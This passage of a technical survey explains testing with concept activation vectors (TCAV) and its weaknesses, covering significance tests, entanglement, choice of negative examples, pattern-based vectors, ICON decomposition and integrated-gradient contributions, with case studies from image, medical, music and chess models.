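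Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, found this kind of failure in practice. They tested GoogLeNet on concepts and classes that seemed unrelated, pairing colours with "apron" and textures with "great white shark", and every pair was significant under the t-test. They proposed a permutation test instead, which shuffles the labels of the concept examples, trains a vector on the shuffled labels, and counts how often such a vector gets a score at least as extreme as the real one. When they used this test with their own variant of TCAV, none of the unrelated pairs was significant after correction. At the last layer, no pair would be significant under the permutation test, because every shuffled vector also scores 0 or 1. That is the right result, since the score at that layer carries almost no information. However, Pfau and colleagues chose the unrelated pairs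 by intuition, and GoogLeNet may well respond to some colours when it classifies aprons.

Redrawing the concept photographs as well as the random ones makes the test more demanding. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) does this in each of its 20 runs per concept. But it draws them all from one pool, so a flaw shared by the whole pool would remain in every run. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends using concept examples from other hospitals and scanners, along with control concepts that should have no effect. These precautions help check what the vector represents, which more retraining cannot do.

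### Why more random photographs may not settle the score

Wenkmann and Garreau studied how much the results vary with the choice of random examples. The variance of the CAV falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples, and they found the same pattern in experiments on images, tables, text and image-and-text models. The variance of the TCAV score, however, often stopped falling as N grew. They attribute this to inputs whose sensitivity is close to zero, because a small change in the CAV can flip the sign of that sensitivity.

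For example, suppose the true sensitivity of one zebra photograph is positive, and measurements of it made with 100 random photographs have a standard deviation equal to that true value. If the errors follow a bell curve, the measured sensitivity is positive 84% of the time. With 400 random photographs, the standard deviation halves and the measured sensitivity is positive 98% of the time. But if the true sensitivity is zero, the measurement is equally likely to be positive or negative, however many random photographs are used.

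They advise dividing the random photographs among several runs and averaging the scores. Schnoor and colleagues dispute this, and the example partly supports each side. Splitting 400 photographs into four runs of 100 cuts the variance for the zero-sensitivity photograph from 0.25 to 0.06. For the other photograph, it raises the variance from 0.022 to 0.033 and lowers the expected result from 98% to 84%. Averaging thus makes the score more stable when the sensitivity is near zero, but moves clear results towards 50%. Schnoor and colleagues instead train one CAV on all the examples and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, so that a sensitivity near zero counts as about a half. Under their statistical model, this can match the average of the separate runs with no more variance.

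### Comparing one concept with another

Related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often have similar CAVs, because both sets of photographs differ from random ones in much the same way. To separate them, Kim and colleagues train the classifier to distinguish one concept from the other and call the result a relative CAV. With more than two concepts, the negative examples are images of all the other concepts, such as dotted and meshed textures when the concept is "striped".

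A relative CAV only compares concepts with each other. If the vector for brown over black hair has a TCAV score of 0.75, the vector for black over brown points in the opposite direction and scores 0.25, provided no sensitivity is zero. One of the two colours can therefore look important even if hair colour hardly affects the class. Many of the results from 2018 use relative CAVs, so a high score in them shows a concept's importance only relative to the alternatives tested.

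### What Kim and colleagues found in two image classifiers

Before using the vectors, Kim and colleagues checked them by eye. They sorted photographs by how closely their activations aligned with a CAV. The pictures of stripes closest to a "CEO" vector showed pinstripes, and the pictures of neckties closest to a "model women" vector showed women wearing them. They also adjusted a random image until it activated a CAV as strongly as possible, which produced recognisable knitted textures and corgis. Sorting is an easy way to look for the kind of flaw that the significance test misses. For example, the pinstripes suggest that the "CEO" vector carries information about business clothes.

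They then tested GoogLeNet and a later network, Inception V3. Several results matched common sense: "red" mattered for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. Using only 30 photographs per concept, they also found that "arms" mattered more for dumbbells than the other concepts they tried. This agreed with earlier work in which images generated to represent a dumbbell included an arm holding it.

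Other results pointed to bias. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron", and one of the race concepts was relevant to "ping-pong ball", more strongly in layers closer to the output. The training labels did not include gender or race. These findings are a good reason to investigate such a network, and the ping-pong result agrees with an earlier study that used a different approach. But Kim and colleagues overstate the method when they say on their code page that it shows "how much" race or gender mattered, because the TCAV score counts how often the response is positive, regardless of its size. The photographs that define "female" may also differ from the comparison photographs in clothing or setting, and the vector would include that difference.

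Kim and colleagues also measured how accurately the linear classifiers separated concepts at each layer on held-out examples. Colours were easy to separate throughout the network, while objects and people became easier in later layers. In a small trial, they altered random noise and a photograph without a zebra until the network classified both as zebras. The TCAV scores for these images had a different pattern from those for real zebras. This difference might help to detect such attacks, but they did not build a defence on it.

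### The caption experiment

None of these results could be checked against a known right answer, so Kim and colleagues built a dataset that would provide one. It contained photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption written into the image. They trained four networks, each with a different level of noise in the captions. At zero noise, the caption always named the class. At a noise level of 0.3, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption 30% of the time. A network could learn to classify from the picture, the caption or both.

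To get an approximate ground truth, they tested each network on photographs without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have learned to use the picture. They then trained one CAV on each class's pictures and another on its captions, with all the pixels outside the caption shuffled.

The TCAV scores followed the ground truth closely. For cabs, all four networks had high accuracy on images without captions, and the picture concept scored higher than the caption concept in each. For cucumbers, accuracy on images without captions rose as the captions became noisier, and so did the picture concept's TCAV score.

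Next, they asked whether people could find the same answers from saliency maps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and used the networks with 0% and 100% noise. Each worker judged one network in six tasks, one for each combination of the three classes and two saliency methods, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. In each task, the worker saw four photographs with their maps, rated the importance of the picture and the caption on ten-point scales, and gave a confidence rating.

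The workers rated the right concept as more important 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were very confident in their wrong answers about as often as in their right ones. For any given class and network, at most one of the two types of map led to the correct answer.

This is good evidence that people can confidently misread saliency maps, but it isn't a fair comparison between the methods. The workers, who might know nothing about neural networks, judged only the saliency maps, while the researchers themselves compared the TCAV scores with the ground truth. A fairer test would have shown TCAV scores to a second group of workers or turned the maps into numbers too. The second option is easy with integrated gradients, because completeness lets researchers add up the attributions inside the caption and compare them with those in the rest of the picture.

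TCAV also had an advantage because it was tested on the two relevant concepts, the picture and the caption. In an ordinary audit, nobody knows beforehand which concepts matter. The ground truth is also incomplete, because high accuracy without captions shows that the picture is enough for the network, but the network may still rely on the caption when there is one.

### A model that grades eye disease

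The medical example in the 2018 paper is diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that threatens sight. The network graded photographs of the retina from 0 (no disease) to 4 (most severe). Doctors grade the disease by specific signs, such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels and scars from laser treatment, and Kim and colleagues used these signs as concepts.

For grade 4, the signs that doctors use had high TCAV scores and an irrelevant sign had a low score. For grade 1, a type of aneurysm that indicates a more severe grade also scored fairly high. This was consistent with the network often giving grade 2 to patients who had grade 1. A doctor consulted for the study said she would want the model to give that sign less weight for grade 1.

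This result is more convincing than the one from photographs of fire engines because it matches a known error. But it comes from one model and one doctor, and Kim and colleagues did not test whether reducing the model's response to aneurysms would correct its grades.

### Singers' voices in music models

Researchers have since applied concept vectors to music. In *Beyond Genre*, Gebhardt, Kuhle and Bektur (2025) looked for bias in four models that turn recordings into lists of numbers for tasks such as search and tagging. They used more than 22,000 tracks to define concepts for the singer's gender and for seven languages. They balanced the training examples within each genre so that a "female vocals" vector would not just separate pop from metal. They trained 500 vectors per concept on different subsets of the examples.

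These models have no class score to differentiate, so Gebhardt and colleagues instead define the "TCAV score" as the share of a genre's tracks whose activations fall on the concept's side of the classifier's boundary. Unlike the original score, which measures how an output responds to the concept, theirs measures what the activations contain.

In MERT, which was trained on music, the TCAV scores for female vocals were well below 0.5 for metal, rock and hip-hop, and above 0.5 for electronic music, R&B and soul. Classical music scored low in MERT and high in the other three models. MuQ-MuLan, which was trained on music paired with text, had the most extreme scores. Gebhardt and colleagues suggest that the text strengthened cultural associations.

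They find it notable that MuQ-MuLan had such strong scores although its classifiers were the least accurate for this concept, but the classifiers' errors help explain the scores. If half the test tracks in a genre have female singers, a classifier that made no errors would put half on the female side and score 0.5. A score far from 0.5 therefore requires more errors in one direction than the other, such as classifying women who sing metal as men. The same reasoning explains why Whisper, a speech recognition model whose classifiers identified Portuguese almost perfectly, scored near 0.5 for Portuguese in most genres.

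Gebhardt and colleagues also used the vectors to correct a ranking. In MuQ-MuLan, a vector for hip-hop ranked male singers too high, even in a test set with equal numbers of men and women. Mixing in more of the "female vocals" vector steadily reduced the share of men in the top half. Some reduction was inevitable, since fully replacing the hip-hop vector would rank tracks by female vocals alone. It would be more useful to know how much can be mixed in before the top tracks stop being good examples of hip-hop, which the experiment did not measure.

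### Chess concepts without names

AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, learned entirely by playing against itself, yet *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* showed that many human chess concepts can be read from its activations. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched for concepts that humans did not have. Been Kim also worked on this study.

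Nobody can collect examples of an unknown concept, so Schut and colleagues took theirs from AlphaZero's search, which explores many possible continuations before each move and selects one. They looked for a vector with few non-zero entries along which positions in the selected continuation scored higher than those in the rejected ones. The 2023 version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tested the procedure on known concepts using labelled positions. In one late layer, the vectors correctly ordered 99% of new cases for concepts about the pieces on the board, but only 76% for concepts taken from the chess engine Stockfish.

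They kept a vector only if it was teachable. To test this, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that fitted the vector, and checked whether this improved its performance on other such positions more than training on random positions did. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates. A further filter, which favoured vectors that fitted AlphaZero's games better than human games, removed 27.1% of the rest.

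Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then solved puzzles built from the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and solved new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%, counting AlphaZero's move as correct. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and got worse on 2.

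The study avoids the problem of misleading labels because it leaves the concepts unlabeled and tests whether a student can use them. The evidence is strong for the weaker program, because training on random positions helped it much less. The study made no such comparison for the grandmasters, who may have learned only to look for stranger moves than usual. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility and call the result a proof of concept.

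### Concept signals in transformers

Most language models and many image models are transformers. A transformer layer computes a separate activation for each token, which in an image is a small patch. An analyst who wants one CAV has to decide how to combine these activations. The melanoma audit, for example, averages them.

Goldberg, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The SuperActivator Mechanism*, found that averaging can hide evidence that a concept is present. They multiplied each token's activation by a concept vector to score how strongly the token matched the concept. Even in the best layers, only about 40% of the tokens that belonged to a concept scored higher than 98% of the unrelated tokens. In a photograph of a dog reflected in a car mirror, the patches around the dog scored fairly high for "person". But most images that did contain a concept had at least one token with an extremely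 high score for it.

This suggests looking only at the highest-scoring token. Goldberg and colleagues used this rule to detect concepts in a Llama model that takes both images and text, testing it on COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs. The rule reached an F1 score of 0.83 out of 1, a measure that counts both missed cases and false alarms. Averaging over tokens reached 0.67, and asking the model directly, 0.69. The rule worked best with a threshold so high that only 5% to 10% of the concept's own tokens passed it.

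Goldberg and colleagues trace the pattern to attention, the step in which each token takes in information from others. If part of the network both looks for a concept and writes it back into the activations, any gap between two tokens' scores is multiplied at each layer by

1 + λγV

where γ and λ measure how strongly that part looks for the concept and writes it, and V is a weighted variance of the scores. The factor is always above 1, and under the conditions they describe it is larger for tokens that already score high, so a few tokens pull away from the rest. The proof treats a simplified form of attention, but disabling the relevant parts in real models did shrink the gaps more than disabling random parts.

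The highest-scoring tokens also gave integrated gradients a better target. Goldberg and colleagues used it and eight other attribution methods to find where in an input a concept appears. On COCO and a set of student essays, the methods located the concept at least as accurately when they explained an input's match to the average of its own top tokens as when they explained its match to the general concept vector. These experiments test whether and where a concept is present, but not whether a class score responds to it, so computing a TCAV score for a transformer still requires the gradient.

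## Whether a concept vector isolates its concept

The significance test for TCAV scores cannot show whether a vector labelled "striped" represents stripes. In *Explaining Explainability*, Angus Nicolson and colleagues study three ways a vector can fail to match its label. It may mean something different in another layer, it may represent other concepts as well, or it may depend on where in the picture the concept appears.

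For their experiments, the researchers built Elements, a dataset of artificial images with four objects each. Every object has a colour, a shape and a texture, and the classes are combinations of these, such as "striped triangles". Because the researchers decide which combinations occur, they know which concepts define each class.

### The same concept in different layers

TCAV tests one layer at a time, but people usually want to know about the whole network. Let f be the computation that turns the activation a₁ of one layer into the activation a₂ of a later one. Two concept vectors, v₁ and v₂, are consistent if, for every input,

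f(a₁ + v₁) = a₂ + v₂

A step along either vector then has the same effect on everything that follows. Nicolson and colleagues prove that this is possible only if f is a linear function plus a function that repeats at intervals of v₁. Networks with ReLUs are unlikely to have this form. For a single ReLU and v₁ = 1, the step raises the output by 1 if the activation is 2 but has no effect if it is −3, so no single v₂ can match the change in both cases.

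The TCAV scores themselves are better evidence, because hardly any network could meet so strict a definition. For each pair of class and concept, the researchers found the share of layers, p, whose score was above the average for random vectors, and calculated |2p − 1|. The result is 1 if all the layers give the same direction of response and 0 if they are evenly split. It averaged 0.841 on Elements and 0.868 on a selection of ImageNet classes and concepts, so on average 92% to 93% of the layers gave the same direction. But for 23% of the pairs in Elements and 14% in ImageNet, at least a quarter of the layers gave the opposite direction to the rest.

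Some layers gave contradictory results. In Elements, "cross" appeared to raise the score for "solid red squares" at one layer and lower it at the next. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, "striped" seemed to matter for tigers and leopards in a late layer but not in earlier ones. The linear classifiers were above 93% accurate for the shapes and above 96% for stripes in all of these layers, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one layer's result over another's.

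When layers give contradictory scores, each score may be correct about a different aspect of the concept. When the researchers generated images to match the "car" vectors, the earlier layers produced boxy shapes and the later ones produced whole sections of cars. They recommend testing several layers instead of assuming that one represents the whole network. Agreement between layers is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a flaw in the example photographs, because every layer's vector comes from the same photographs.

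### When "red" also means "triangle"

A concept vector is entangled if it represents a concept other than its label. Formally, the "red" vector is entangled with "triangle" if its dot product with the activation is higher for every example with a triangle than for any example without one. In practice, researchers usually compare two vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

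Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on three versions of Elements:

| Which objects are red? | Similarity of the "red" and "triangle" vectors |
|---|---|
| Any shape can be red | no positive association |
| Only triangles can be red, but they can also be blue or green | slightly positive |
| All triangles are red, and nothing else is | nearly as high as between two "red" vectors |

Even in the unrestricted version, the vectors for different colours pointed partly away from one another, because an object can have only one colour. The "red" vector therefore also means "not blue" and "not green".

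The researchers then computed TCAV scores for the class "striped triangles". In the unrestricted version, only "stripes" and "triangle" scored high across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" also scored high, although colour isn't part of the class definition. The network had correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so the researchers thought it unlikely that it was using red. They concluded that entanglement had made the score misleading.

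They may be right, but the absence of errors does not prove it. Correct answers for blue and green triangles show that the network does not need red. It could still accept red as a substitute for the shape, classifying an object as a striped triangle if it is striped and either triangular or red. When every red object is a triangle, this rule makes no mistakes, so a test set drawn from the same data cannot expose it. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that real test sets tend to contain the same misleading correlations as the training data. Showing the network red striped squares would test for the rule directly. If it classified them as striped triangles, it would be using red, and the high score would be correct.

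Entanglement can also come from the example photographs. In the ImageNet network, the "sidewalk" vector was similar to the "hedge" vector, and many of the example photographs of hedges showed a hedge beside a path. Nicolson and colleagues advise checking whether the vectors of related concepts have the similarities an analyst would expect, which can reveal a bad vector but does not repair it.

### Stripes on the left

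If all the striped examples have their stripes on the left, the vector may represent "stripes on the left". Nicolson and colleagues call a vector spatially dependent when its dot product with the activation is higher for every example with the concept in one place than for every example with the concept in another.

In a convolutional network, a concept activation vector (CAV) can depend on where the concept appears in the image. Each layer has a group of numbers for every position on a coarse grid, and so does the CAV. Researchers can map this dependence by calculating the length of the CAV's part at each position. For example, with two positions and two numbers at each, a CAV for stripes of (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0) has a length of 1 on the left and 0 on the right. The gradient on the right then does not affect the conceptual sensitivity, however strongly the network responds to stripes there.

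Spatial dependence can be useful if the analyst creates it on purpose. The researchers trained a network on classes that depend on position, such as "striped triangles on the left", and made separate vectors for stripes on each side. For that class, "stripes on the left" scored high, while the score for "stripes on the right" was often not significant. Such a pair can show whether a network treats a concept differently depending on its position. A vision transformer gave similar results, with smaller differences.

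### A melanoma classifier

To see the effects of these problems in practice, Nicolson and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma in photographs of skin lesions. It ranked a random melanoma above a random harmless lesion 91% of the time. They took twelve clinical concepts, including regular and irregular forms of the same sign, from a dataset labelled by experts, and labelled three possible confounders themselves: dark corners, dark borders and rulers.

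With random images as the negative examples, the linear classifiers for the clinical concepts were only 50% to 65% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. Accuracy rose to between 60% and 75% when the negative examples were images that experts had marked "absent" for the sign. The classifiers for the confounders were 80% to 90% accurate, probably because the confounders are visually simple.

The TCAV scores did not reveal the problem. They looked much the same with either set of negatives, many were consistent across layers, and the irregular signs scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect.

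The similarities between vectors were less reassuring. With the "absent" negatives, the vector for regular vascular structures had a similarity of 0.11 with the vector for irregular ones, its supposed opposite, but zero or less with the vector for every other concept. This pattern disappeared with random negatives. The researchers suspect that the opposites had similar vectors because they shared a set of negatives, and conclude that neither set of clinical vectors can give meaningful scores.

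A simple explanation for the similarity is that regular and irregular vascular structures are both vascular structures, so a vector that separates either kind from images with none will partly represent the presence of vascular structures. Such a vector is useful, but its label is wrong. A relative CAV, trained to separate regular from irregular structures, would come closer to representing regularity.

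The confounders had better vectors, but their results were still unclear. The evidence that the network responds to dark corners was weak. For rulers, the response was positive at one layer and negative at a later one, although the two classifiers' accuracies differed by less than one percentage point. The vector for dark borders was strongest along the top of the image. Randomly flipping the example photographs made the confounders' classifiers more accurate and more of their scores significant, but it hardly changed this bias toward the top.

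Nicolson and colleagues also reviewed papers that used CAVs in medical imaging and computer vision. Almost none had checked for any of the three problems, and those that had did so only by testing several layers.

### Separating a concept is not the same as representing it

A classifier's vector can point the wrong way even when the examples are perfect. Imagine a layer with two units. The first unit's activation is the concept (1 for striped, 0 for plain) plus some noise, and the second unit's activation is the same noise on its own:

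| Photograph | Noise | a₁ | a₂ | a₁ − a₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Striped | −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 |
| Plain | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Plain | −2 | −2 | −2 | 0 |

Neither unit alone separates the striped photographs from the plain ones, but the difference a₁ − a₂ separates them perfectly. The classifier's direction is therefore (1, −1), or (0.71, −0.71) when scaled to length 1. The negative weight on a₂ cancels the noise and does not mean that stripes lower a₂.

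If a model's class score is a₂, stripes have no effect on it. But the score's gradient is (0, 1), so its conceptual sensitivity along the classifier's vector is −0.71 for every photograph, and stripes appear to lower the score. If the class score were −a₂, the sensitivity would be +0.71 and the TCAV score would be 1, the highest possible.

Subtracting the averages gives the right answer. The striped photographs have an average activation of (1.5, 0.5) and the plain ones (0.5, 0.5). The difference is (1, 0), which gives both models a sensitivity of zero.

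Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, show this problem with similar two-dimensional examples and propose pattern-based CAVs as a remedy. A classifier predicts the concept label t from the activations. A pattern-based CAV comes from the reverse calculation, which predicts each unit's activation from the label:

vⱼ = cov(aⱼ, t) / var(t)

With yes-or-no labels, the pattern-based CAV is the difference between the average activations for examples with the concept and those without it. It handles units of different scale correctly. If one unit's activations are a thousand times larger, a classifier can separate the examples with a weight a thousand times smaller, whereas that unit's entry in the pattern-based CAV grows in proportion to its activations.

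Pattern-based CAVs assume that the concept shifts each unit's average activation and that everything else averages out between the two sets of photographs. They no longer require the direction that best separates the examples to be the direction of the concept. If the noise in the example comes from grass and is on average 0.5 higher in the striped photographs, the difference in average activations becomes (1.5, 0.5), and the model that depends only on a₂ appears to respond positively to stripes. The method therefore removes the effect of unrelated noise, but not of anything that tends to accompany the concept.

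Pahde and colleagues compared pattern-based CAVs with classifiers' vectors on concepts they could add or remove, such as a timestamp on skin photographs or extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands. They took the change in activation from adding a concept as its true direction. In all 13 convolutional layers of a VGG16 network, the pattern-based CAVs were closer to the true direction, although the classifiers separated the examples better. This result was almost guaranteed, since the true direction is itself a difference between activations with and without the concept. But that difference is a sensible definition of a concept's direction for anyone who wants to know what adding the concept would do.

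An experiment on correcting networks provides more independent evidence. The researchers retrained a ResNet-18 that relied on the timestamp, penalising any response along the timestamp's vector. When every test image had a timestamp, the original network was 54% accurate. Retraining with the pattern-based vector raised this to 73%, while none of the classifiers' vectors got it above 60%. However, the pattern-based vector also reduced accuracy on images without timestamps from 84% to 76%, while with the classifiers' vectors it stayed at 82% or more.

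Pahde and colleagues also computed TCAV scores for artificial birds whose class depended on a single body part, so the network had to use that part. With pattern-based vectors, the scores were as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested. This measure ignores direction, so a score of 0 for a part the network needs would also count as a success. They still recommend the classifier's vector for detecting whether a concept is present.

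### Compared with which photographs?

A concept vector depends on the negative examples as much as on the positive ones, as the difference of averages shows. In the earlier example, the striped photographs had an average activation of (4, 5) and the random ones (1, 1), which gave a CAV of (0.6, 0.8). If the negatives are instead plain horses with an average of (4, 1), the difference is (0, 4) and the CAV is (0, 1). For a class score with a gradient of (1, −0.5), the sensitivity to "striped" is 0.2 with the random photographs and −0.5 with the horses.

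Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025), in *Concept Activation Vectors*, call the choice of negatives "rather arbitrary" and largely overlooked. Adding more photographs from the same source does not help, because it only makes the vector a more precise estimate of the difference for that source. Switching between several popular ways of computing the vector does not help either. Schnoor and colleagues prove that FastCAV, a recent method that points from the overall average to the concept's average, has exactly the same direction as the difference of averages. Ridge regression, a common linear classifier, comes close to that direction when its penalty on large weights is strong and the two sets are the same size. Agreement between these methods is therefore not evidence that the vector is right.

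Their formula for the vector's variance also adds something to Wenkmann and Garreau's finding that the variance falls as 1/N with the number of random photographs. That finding treats the concept photographs as fixed. If someone else might have chosen different ones, the covariance of the difference of averages is

Σ₁/n₁ + Σ₂/n₂

where Σ₁ and Σ₂ describe the spread of the activations in the two sets, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of photographs. Suppose both sets have the same spread. With 50 photographs in each, the multiplier is 1/50 + 1/50 = 0.04. Using 5,000 random photographs instead of 50 lowers it only to about 0.02, because the 50 concept photographs still contribute their share. Wenkmann and Garreau give 50 as the average number of examples per concept in Broden, a widely used collection, so this limit will often matter. They also cite work in which vectors for the same concept,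 trained on different collections, had low cosine similarity.

Whoever supplies the concept examples can influence the result, because TCAV scores depend heavily on a few photographs. Brown and Kvinge (2022), in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification*, showed that subtle changes to the concept examples can make an important concept look irrelevant, or an unrelated one look important. Readers relying on someone else's TCAV scores therefore need to know where the examples came from.

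### Finding concept vectors together

Analysts usually find each concept vector separately, so two vectors can overlap. In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) instead find all the vectors at once and push them towards being perpendicular. They start from pattern-based CAVs and add a penalty to the training objective, equal to α times the sum of the squared cosine similarities between different vectors. A larger α makes the vectors closer to perpendicular, but they may then represent their concepts less well.

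On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, the vectors became almost perpendicular to one another and on average separated the concepts only slightly less well than before. Separation improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". It fell sharply when α was very large.

The researchers edited images of faces by moving each face's internal representation along a concept vector. The ordinary "necktie" vector added a necktie but also a moustache and glasses, because the three often occur together in the data. The perpendicular vector added mainly the necktie.

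In one test, a timestamp appeared on 40% of the photographs of blond people and 0.5% of the others, so that a network would learn to use it. A white box appeared on half of the photographs with a timestamp and a tenth of those without. Using the pattern-based vector to remove the timestamp's direction from the activations raised accuracy a little on photographs with timestamps but clearly lowered it on clean ones. With the perpendicular vector, the network did well on both. This confirms that pattern-based CAVs do not by themselves separate concepts that occur together.

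The method no longer assumes that each vector can be found alone, but it does assume that the network represents different concepts in perpendicular directions. A layer has enough units for this, but the network may not use them that way. Suppose the true directions of two concepts are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), which have a similarity of 0.6. Rotating them apart equally until they are perpendicular moves the first to about (0.95, −0.32). A model with a gradient of (0, 1) does not respond to the first concept, yet its measured sensitivity is now −0.32. So if the overlap is real, removing it creates the same kind of error as the noise in the earlier example.

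Concept activation regions, which Jonathan Crabbé and Mihaela van der Schaar introduced in 2022, do not assume that a flat boundary can separate a concept's examples from the rest. As Wenkmann and Garreau describe them, they use a classifier that can draw a curved boundary, so the concept becomes a region of activations instead of a direction. This suits a concept with several distinct forms, but the computing time grows with the square of the number of random examples. The method also doesn't remove entanglement. If the examples of stripes show striped animals on grass, the region will include the grass too.

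### Sharing out a layer's variation

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, argue that all these repairs leave the main mistake in place, which is to examine one concept at a time. Their method starts from a list of concepts, to which it adds the correct answer (such as the diagnosis), and divides the variation in a layer's activations among them:

1. Find the weighted combination of concepts and the weighted combination of units that vary together most strongly.
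2. Subtract what this pair explains and look for the next pair, until a new pair adds almost nothing.
3. Within each pair, take the concepts in order of weight. The one with the largest weight gets all the variation it can explain, and each of the others gets only what is left.
4. Add up each concept's shares, and report the variation that nothing on the list explains.

The researchers tested this on simulated brain images, where they could measure each concept's true importance by changing it. Their error measure runs from 0 for a perfect match to 1 for complete disagreement. Two layers before the output, ICON's error was 0.34, compared with 0.52 for the best of seven other methods. One layer later, the errors were 0.22 and 0.39. At the output, an ordinary regression did slightly better than ICON.

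ICON's main strength is that it assigns little importance to concepts that are merely correlated with important ones. In one experiment, a network for classifying skin lesions was trained on images without the dark circular frame seen when looking through a microscope. The researchers added such frames to the audit images, mostly to those of melanomas. ICON assigned the frame less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, however strongly it was correlated with melanoma. A linear probe assigned it up to 12%. CAVs, including a covariance-based version of the same type as pattern-based CAVs, also assigned it substantial importance.

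They also applied ICON to a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to sex, while a linear probe also pointed to body mass index and other health measures. When they retrained the network on a sample in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. The new sample was smaller, which may explain part of the fall, but the result fits ICON's findings better than the probe's.

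ICON drops the assumption that a concept can be judged in isolation, but it assumes that its list includes the concepts that matter, that the layer represents them linearly, and that shared variation belongs to the strongest concept. The last assumption is a convention, and it can hide a concept that the model uses. Suppose a model's output is 1.1 times one concept plus 1.0 times another, each concept has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.6. If only these two are on the list, ICON's rule gives 82% of the variation to the first and 18% to the second, although the model weights them almost equally. A shortcut that correlates strongly with the correct answer can lose most of its share in the same way, because the correct answer is also on the list.

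The unexplained share can help show that the list of concepts is incomplete. In a network that estimated people's age from brain scans, about 22% of the variation in the output did not correspond to age or any of the 30 concepts. This could be due to a missing concept or a listed one that the network represents non-linearly, and the figure doesn't show which. ICON also doesn't use the gradient, so a concept's large share in a hidden layer does not show that the output responds to it. Rane and colleagues recommend following a concept through the layers to the output, then using other methods to test the concepts that remain.

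## From sensitivity to a concept to the concept's contribution

Even a CAV that isolates stripes perfectly gives TCAV only a slope. Take a layer with two units, one for stripes and one for a horse-like body, and a zebra score of h = 3a₁ + a₂. The CAV for stripes is (1, 0). A photograph of a plain brown horse has the activation (0, 1) and a score of 1. An analyst could report three different numbers for stripes:

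| Quantity | How to get it | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Response | take the slope of the score along the CAV | 3 |
| Contribution | find the part of the score due to stripes, compared with an activation of (0, 0) | 0 |
| Causal effect | paint stripes on the horse, photograph it again and compare the scores | +2.6 |

The response is large although the horse has no stripes, so a hundred photographs of plain horses would give "striped" a TCAV score of 1. The contribution is zero because the stripe unit is 0 in both the photograph and the reference. For the causal effect, we assume that the paint also breaks up the animal's outline, which changes the activation to (1, 0.6) and the score to 3.6.

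### Integrating along a concept vector

Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, get a contribution by joining integrated gradients to TCAV. They choose a reference activation a′, which plays the part of the baseline. For an activation a and a CAV v of length 1, the contribution of the concept is

(a − a′) · v × ∫₀¹ ∇h(a′ + α(a − a′)) · v dα

The first factor is the distance between the activation and the reference, measured along the CAV. The integral is the average conceptual sensitivity on the straight line between them. Their product equals the integrated gradient for an axis along the CAV, after the layer's axes are rotated to include one. Unlike a TCAV score, it gives the size of the concept's contribution in units of the output, and it applies to a single photograph. Averaging it over a class gives a global score.

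The four photographs from the earlier TCAV example show how much this changes. The class score was h = a₁ × a₂ and the CAV was (0.6, 0.8). With a reference of (0, 0):

| Activation | Score | Conceptual sensitivity | Distance along the CAV | Average sensitivity | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 2 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| (−1, 2) | −2 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| (−2, 1) | −2 | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
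| (3, 1) | 3 | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

For (−2, 1), the sensitivity is negative but the contribution is positive, because the photograph has less of the concept than the reference and the concept lowers the score there. For (3, 1), the concept contributes 3.9, more than the whole score, and the direction perpendicular to the CAV contributes −0.9, which brings the total back to 3. Completeness therefore holds for a full set of perpendicular directions but not for one CAV or several that overlap. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge this, though they rarely saw contributions above 1 in their experiments, where the output was a probability.

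### Which reference activation?

The reference can be the activation for a black or white image, or one for which the model's output is neutral. Schrouff and colleagues add two kinds that remove the concept from the activation itself. One is the activation minus a fixed multiple of the CAV. The other is the activation moved along the CAV to the boundary of the concept classifier, where the concept is rated equally likely to be present or absent. Both differ from the original activation only along the CAV, so the contribution is h(a) − h(a′).

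These references give very different answers for the plain horse. Suppose the classifier's boundary lies at a stripe reading of 0.5:

| Reference | Activation | Contribution of stripes |
|---|---|---|
| Empty image | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Same horse, at the classifier's boundary | (0.5, 1) | −1.5 |
| Same horse, minus one CAV | (−1, 1) | +3 |

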